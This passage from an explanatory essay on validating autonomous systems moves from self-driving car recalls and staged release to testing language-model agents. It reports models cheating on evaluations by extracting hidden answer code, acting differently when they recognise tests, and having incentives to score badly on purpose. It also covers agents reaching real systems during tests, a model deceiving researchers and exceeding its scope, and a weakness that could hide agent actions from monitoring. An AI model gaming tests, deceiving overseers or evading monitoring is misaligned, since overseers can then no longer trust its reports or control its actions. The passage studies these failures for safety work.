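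Testing tow trucks and pickups separately would not have covered this combination, nor would testing only correctly towed vehicles. The second crash also shows that a fleet's vehicles do not fail independently, because they run the same software.

Recall counts are a poor way to compare companies, because a company that monitors its fleet closely will probably find more faults. Defect descriptions are more useful, because other developers can check whether their own cars would handle a badly towed pickup or a person under the bumper, and add both scenarios to their tests.

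### Releasing a system in stages

Both faults appeared only once the cars were making real journeys. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that European regulation depends on discovering faults this way. Under Regulation 2022/1426, regulators deal with systems whose behaviour nobody can fully inspect or verify in a laboratory. They limit the operating domain, test the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead of its individual mechanisms, and rely on road tests and surveillance after sale. In his view, they never resolve the risk during approval and have made the public subjects of a continuing experiment.

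His description fits Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that developers cannot drive far enough before release to demonstrate safety, so some uncertainty will remain when the first passengers get in. A regulator that insisted on removing it all would never approve a car. His criticism about consent is harder to answer, because pedestrians, unlike passengers, cannot opt out by choosing another taxi.

Staged release limits the harm if the safety case is wrong. A company starts with few cars, on easier roads or at lower speeds, and expands only if the results meet limits set beforehand. Suppose its cars have ten times as many deaths and reported crashes per mile as human drivers. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, a first stage of 1 million miles would cause an average of 0.11 deaths, but about 19 reported crashes, where human drivers would have about two. The regulator would have good reason to stop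 the trial, probably before anyone died. A first stage of 100 million miles would cause an average of 11 deaths.

A small first stage is unlikely to reveal faults like the one at Cruise. By the company's own estimate, 1 million miles of driving would have had at most a 10 percent chance of including a similar crash. Such faults are more likely to appear after the fleet has grown, when many cars share them. Monitoring therefore has to continue after the final stage, and the regulator needs a quick way to stop the whole fleet.

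Comparing an early fleet with human drivers is also difficult. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, from the British transport research company TRL, cautions that early deployments cover too few miles to compare event rates directly, and that analysts have to adjust for differences in exposure to risk. A fair comparison for a campus shuttle travelling at 15 km/h would be human-driven shuttles on similar routes.

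The regulator also has to hear about problems before they cause injuries. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework* proposes that companies immediately report any collision involving injury, and any event showing that the safety case is no longer valid. Under the second rule, the campus operator would have to report that its shuttle needed 18 metres to stop on ice, even if nobody had been in front of it.

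Manufacturers have objected to broad reporting rules. The Alliance pointed out that one trigger in the draft UN rules, an injury needing medical attention, could include somebody who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. Another trigger, a vehicle being towed away, could follow a minor knock to a sensor. Too many trivial reports could hide important ones, but a regulator can sort reports by severity, whereas it can't examine an event nobody reported.

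Staged release also depends on honest reports. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence the federal investigation of the San Francisco crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The UN rules require vehicles to record safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight, so an investigator can compare the company's account of a crash with the car's data.

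## Validating systems that have no written domain model

Some driving software uses a single neural network to turn camera images into steering and braking commands. A language-model agent receives a request in ordinary words, chooses an action such as opening a file or running a program, reads the result and chooses the next action. Developers train these systems on examples and feedback instead of writing down the objects, actions and constraints that should govern their behaviour.

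Systems with no written domain model lack the part of the Remote Agent that people could read. An engineer who suspected that the camera constraint was missing could look for it in the domain model and add it. A neural network stores what it has learned in millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can simply look up the ones that represent such a rule. Developers can train the network on more examples, but this may change other behaviour, so they have to repeat tests it has already passed.

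The operating domain is also harder to state. Leahy and colleagues consider the concept useful for cars because roads are fairly structured, but point out that a robot in people's homes will face situations that vary in other ways. A language-model agent's domain has even fewer boundaries, since users can ask for almost anything and the web pages it reads can contain anything.

### What formal analysis can still check

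When an agent runs on a large language model, engineers can use a model checker on the ordinary program that passes the agent's actions to other software. The checker tries every possible action at each step, which covers whatever the language model might do. It can't search the language model itself the way it searches a slew model, because the language model has no manageable list of states and nobody has a short formula for "helpful" or "honest".

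Suppose an office agent can read private files and send messages outside the company. Once it has read a private file, the surrounding program blocks its messages unless a person has given approval. The engineers want to be sure that nothing private leaves without an approval given after the agent read the file. The checker finds a violation:

1. The agent asks to send a harmless message, and a person approves.
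2. Before sending anything, the agent reads a private file.
3. It sends the contents of the file, and the program allows this because it has an approval on record.

The engineers can fix this by cancelling any approval whenever the agent reads a private file. The program has to record only two facts, whether the agent has read a private file and whether an approval is in force, so it has four states. The checker can easily show that none of them now allows the violation.

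This proof still holds if the developers replace the language model, because it doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions. But it covers only actions that pass through this program, so it doesn't apply if a fault elsewhere gives the agent another way to send data.

### Choosing tests without a list of parameters

Twenty parameters were enough to describe the inputs to the Remote Agent's planner, but no such list exists for requests in ordinary language. Even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ sequences of 20 words, though most are nonsense.

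Without a written domain model, testers can still define parameters themselves, such as the kind of task, the tools available and whether a web page contains misleading instructions. All-pairs testing then works as before, but testers have less reason to think that one test represents others. With the Remote Agent, testers could tell from the slack in its plans which start times would produce the same activities in the same order. They have no comparable way to tell whether an agent without a domain model will treat two wordings of a request alike, so they have to run both and compare the results, which is a form of metamorphic testing.

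Automated searches for failures are better suited to systems with no written domain model, because they only need a way to supply inputs and observe the results. In autumn 2026, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments where it trains its models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data compression program.

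### Deciding whether a run succeeded

A separate program checked the plan that the Remote Agent's planner produced, and the planner could not influence the check. A software agent, however, often works on the same computer as the files that determine its score, so it may be able to get a good score without doing the task.

#### Three scores for one model

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

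| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 80 percent if it counts as success, and 60 percent (three of the remaining five) if the cheated tasks are left out.

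Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success measures the ability to exploit the test. Excluding attempts that involve cheating would remove many of the model's likely failures if it cheats most on the tasks it can't solve, as it may. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

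METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones. The standard method seems the most sensible for deciding what work to give an agent, because an employer wants the task done within the rules. But it depends on detecting the cheating, which testers could check by planting known examples in the records, as the planchecker's developer did with errors in plans.

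#### Tests that reject correct answers

An honest solution can also fail because the oracle is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, each with tests that decide if a model's solution works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem descriptions of 59.4 percent, or 82 problems:

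- In 49 problems, the tests demanded particular details of the solution. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 26, the tests checked for functions that the description had not requested. One description covered a single fault, but the tests also covered two others.
- The remaining seven had various other flaws.

The auditors chose problems that a model had often failed, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole set. But the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16.4 percent of it. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6 percent. The best published score was already 80.9 percent, so most of the apparent room for improvement consisted of problems with faulty tests.

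Models could pass some of the faulty tests if they had seen the answers during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included details from the software's later release notes. All the leading models the company examined could reproduce an original fix or exact details from a problem description. A higher score could therefore reflect better programming or more exposure to the answers.

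OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the set's tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks and confirmed that 200 were broken, while human engineers working separately identified 249 broken tasks. Some tests were too strict, while others were so weak that incomplete solutions could pass.

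This may help to explain how the best score on SWE-Bench Pro reached 80.3 percent when only about 70 percent of the tasks were sound. Even if the model with that score solved every sound task, it must have passed about a third of the broken ones. Good benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence unless somebody has checked a sample of the passes and failures by hand.

### When the system recognises a test

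The formulas for clean runs don't depend on how a system works, so engineers can still use them for learned systems. But the formulas are valid only if the system behaves in tests as it does in use, and language models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1 of every 100 real tasks, but recognises 90 percent of tests as tests and never misbehaves in those. It then fails only 1 in 1,000 tests (0.1 × 0.01). If tests and real tasks were alike, 299 tests without a failure would rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 with 95 percent confidence, and a team running them would have a 5 percent chance of wrongly accepting this agent. Because the agent recognises most tests, the chance is 74 percent. Running ten times as many tests would bring it back to 5 percent, but the team would need to know what share of tests the agent recognises. If the agent recognises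 all of them, no number of tests will reveal the misbehaviour.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use. The researchers used 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each record, the model answered up to five questions about whether the record came from a test, and the record's score was the share of answers pointing to a test. The researchers then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen test record would score higher than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1.

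The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than each company's older ones, so models released since may do even better.

The researchers also found that all the models tended to judge records produced by Claude models as more like real use, whatever the task. A study that takes its examples of real use from a mixture of models may therefore partly measure differences in writing style.

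These results show that models can recognise tests when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they then behave differently.

#### The rise from 2 to 20.6 percent

In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined what a model wrote in its reasoning when it was not asked such a question. They studied a stage of training meant to improve the abilities of OpenAI's o3 before any safety training. During this stage, o3 was given alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of runs in which it mentioned being in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had reported the rise in September 2025.

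The model had not trained on these alignment tests, so it had not learned to recognise them from practice. On tests of engineering ability, it never wrote that it was in an alignment test. But on both kinds of test, it wrote more and more about how somebody might be grading or watching its work. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because these remarks also became more common in one test where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

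Another comparison suggests that the remarks about being tested depended on incentives. In one version of a question-and-answer test, the model learned that a high score would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. In the other, a low score would prevent deployment. The remarks increased significantly during training only in the first version.

Recognition did not always improve behaviour. In many of the tests, the model misbehaved at least as often at the end of this stage as at the start. However, the earlier research had found that remarks about being tested did influence how often the finished o3 misbehaved.

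Later safety training had mixed effects. In the test where a high score would prevent deployment, reasoning about grading and oversight rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent of runs by the time of release, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, such reasoning fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the second result was a real improvement or whether the model had only stopped writing down its thoughts about the test.

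Reasoning about grading and oversight appears to be much rarer in real use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of sampled conversations with OpenAI's programming agent inside the company, and in about 0.03 percent of sampled ChatGPT turns. These figures come from different models, so the comparison is inexact, but the large gap suggests that the alignment tests did not closely resemble ordinary use.

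#### Making tests harder to recognise

Developers could make tests more like real work. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, reports that the plausibility of the task matters more than the realism of the scenario. For example, a test might contain realistic emails, but it would be an odd coincidence for one inbox to contain both the company's plan to replace an agent and a way for the agent to stop it.

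According to the same research, monitoring a model's output will miss awareness that the model never writes down. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR is concerned that if later models show much less misconduct, they may have learned to avoid detection rather than improved. It thinks that outside evaluators can't tell which is true from ordinary tests before release and need deep access to the company's internal systems.

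### Tests that reached real systems

Testing an agent can also cause harm. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a similar failure at OpenAI, where an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal cybersecurity testing.

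The UK's AI Security Institute had comparable results. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 cybersecurity runs, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*, which relays a report by Live Science. This rate of about 8 percent doesn't indicate how often agents do this in ordinary work. Some of the tasks were difficult or impossible as the testers had set them up, and some agents looked for workarounds when they got stuck.

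A test that goes wrong in this way still provides evidence, since the agent did something it should not have. But the testers were also wrong about their equipment. The Earth Observing-1 satellite team could block and inspect its agent's commands before giving it control. A team testing an agent on a computer network needs an equally reliable barrier, and has to validate it before testing the agent.

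Cutting off an agent's internet access makes it less dangerous but also makes the test less realistic. The agent may detect from the missing connection that it is being tested, and testers can't observe how it would behave on the real internet. They can partly solve this by building convincing copies of websites and services, but someone then has to check those copies, just as engineers have to check a simulator.

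### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

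The decision shows that pre-release tests can stop the release of a commercially important product. It is weaker evidence that the tests catch most such faults, because nobody outside the company can count the ones they missed. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

#### Safety cases for training

Developers usually prepare a safety case before deployment. But in September, a configuration error gave one of OpenAI's research models limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models, strengthened its defences, and resumed training on 1 October without internet access.

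OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on their most advanced models. The documents would cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. Ideally, they would be full safety cases, a goal the company calls an "aspirational north star". It accepts that these will be hard to make as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour can emerge at each level of ability.

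Developers can gather evidence from a smaller training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how, in August, the company kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied models and safeguards on a smaller scale. Working at a smaller scale limits the harm if something goes wrong, but the larger model may behave differently. As with a car's software update, the value of the earlier evidence depends on how confident engineers are that the new version is no worse.

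OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. During research, when developers know least about a model's behaviour, they rely mainly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains access to more systems, they rely more on its own behaviour.

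The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outside reviewers have a smaller but useful role. In a pilot review, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had corrected all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

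### Proposals to restore an explicit model

Some researchers want to bring back something like the domain model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach.

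The Remote Agent had a version of each part in its domain model, its written requirements, and the planchecker that compared each plan with them. The main difference is that a learned system could now propose the actions. For example, a neural network might suggest a turn for a spacecraft. A verifier using the slew model would reject the turn if it brought the camera too close to the Sun, without anyone having to understand how the network chose it.

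The main objection is that nobody can write an adequate world model for most of what learned systems do, or check one if they could write it. A spacecraft turn involves a few angles and a battery, but the effects of an email sent by an agent depend on what its reader does next, and there is no reliable mathematical description of that.

The safety specification is also difficult to write. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, considered it impossible at the time to turn written standards into formal specifications that a program could check. People who agree with a written requirement, such as the United Nations' "competent and careful human driver", may still disagree about the formula a verifier needs.

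One reply is that a world model can include uncertainty. For example, a model of the campus shuttle could allow its braking to take any value from 1 metre per second squared, on ice, to 4 on dry ground. With a half-second delay and a person 15 metres ahead, the verifier would then have to limit the speed v so that

0.5v + v²/2 ≤ 15

The highest permitted speed is 5 metres per second, or 18 km/h, and the proof holds on dry ground and on ice. But it doesn't cover someone who steps out from behind a parked van 5 metres ahead, because the range applies only to braking. If the engineers add this possibility, the shuttle has to pass parked vehicles at just under 10 km/h. If they assume that a person could appear at any distance, the shuttle can never move. Engineers can make up for an uncertain number by being cautious, but they still have to decide which events to include.

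Another reply is to begin with narrow tasks, where a good model is possible. For example, the program that controls the office agent's messages has exactly the states its programmers defined. A verifier could prove that the agent never sends a private file without a valid approval, but not that the person who approved it made a good decision.

Language models could also help write larger world models, but they may leave out safety conditions, as they do with domain models. People would still have to check the result against the real world.

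Engineers can also monitor whether the world model's predictions come true and switch to a safe action when they don't. This works best when errors appear gradually, as when a shuttle's brakes weaken over several days. Leahy and colleagues note that a monitor can detect weaker braking but can't by itself determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, avoid certain conditions or stop altogether. They also call for ways to distinguish a system that has left its operating domain from one whose model of that domain is wrong. In the first case the shuttle may only need to return to its route, but in the second its proof may be wrong even on that route.
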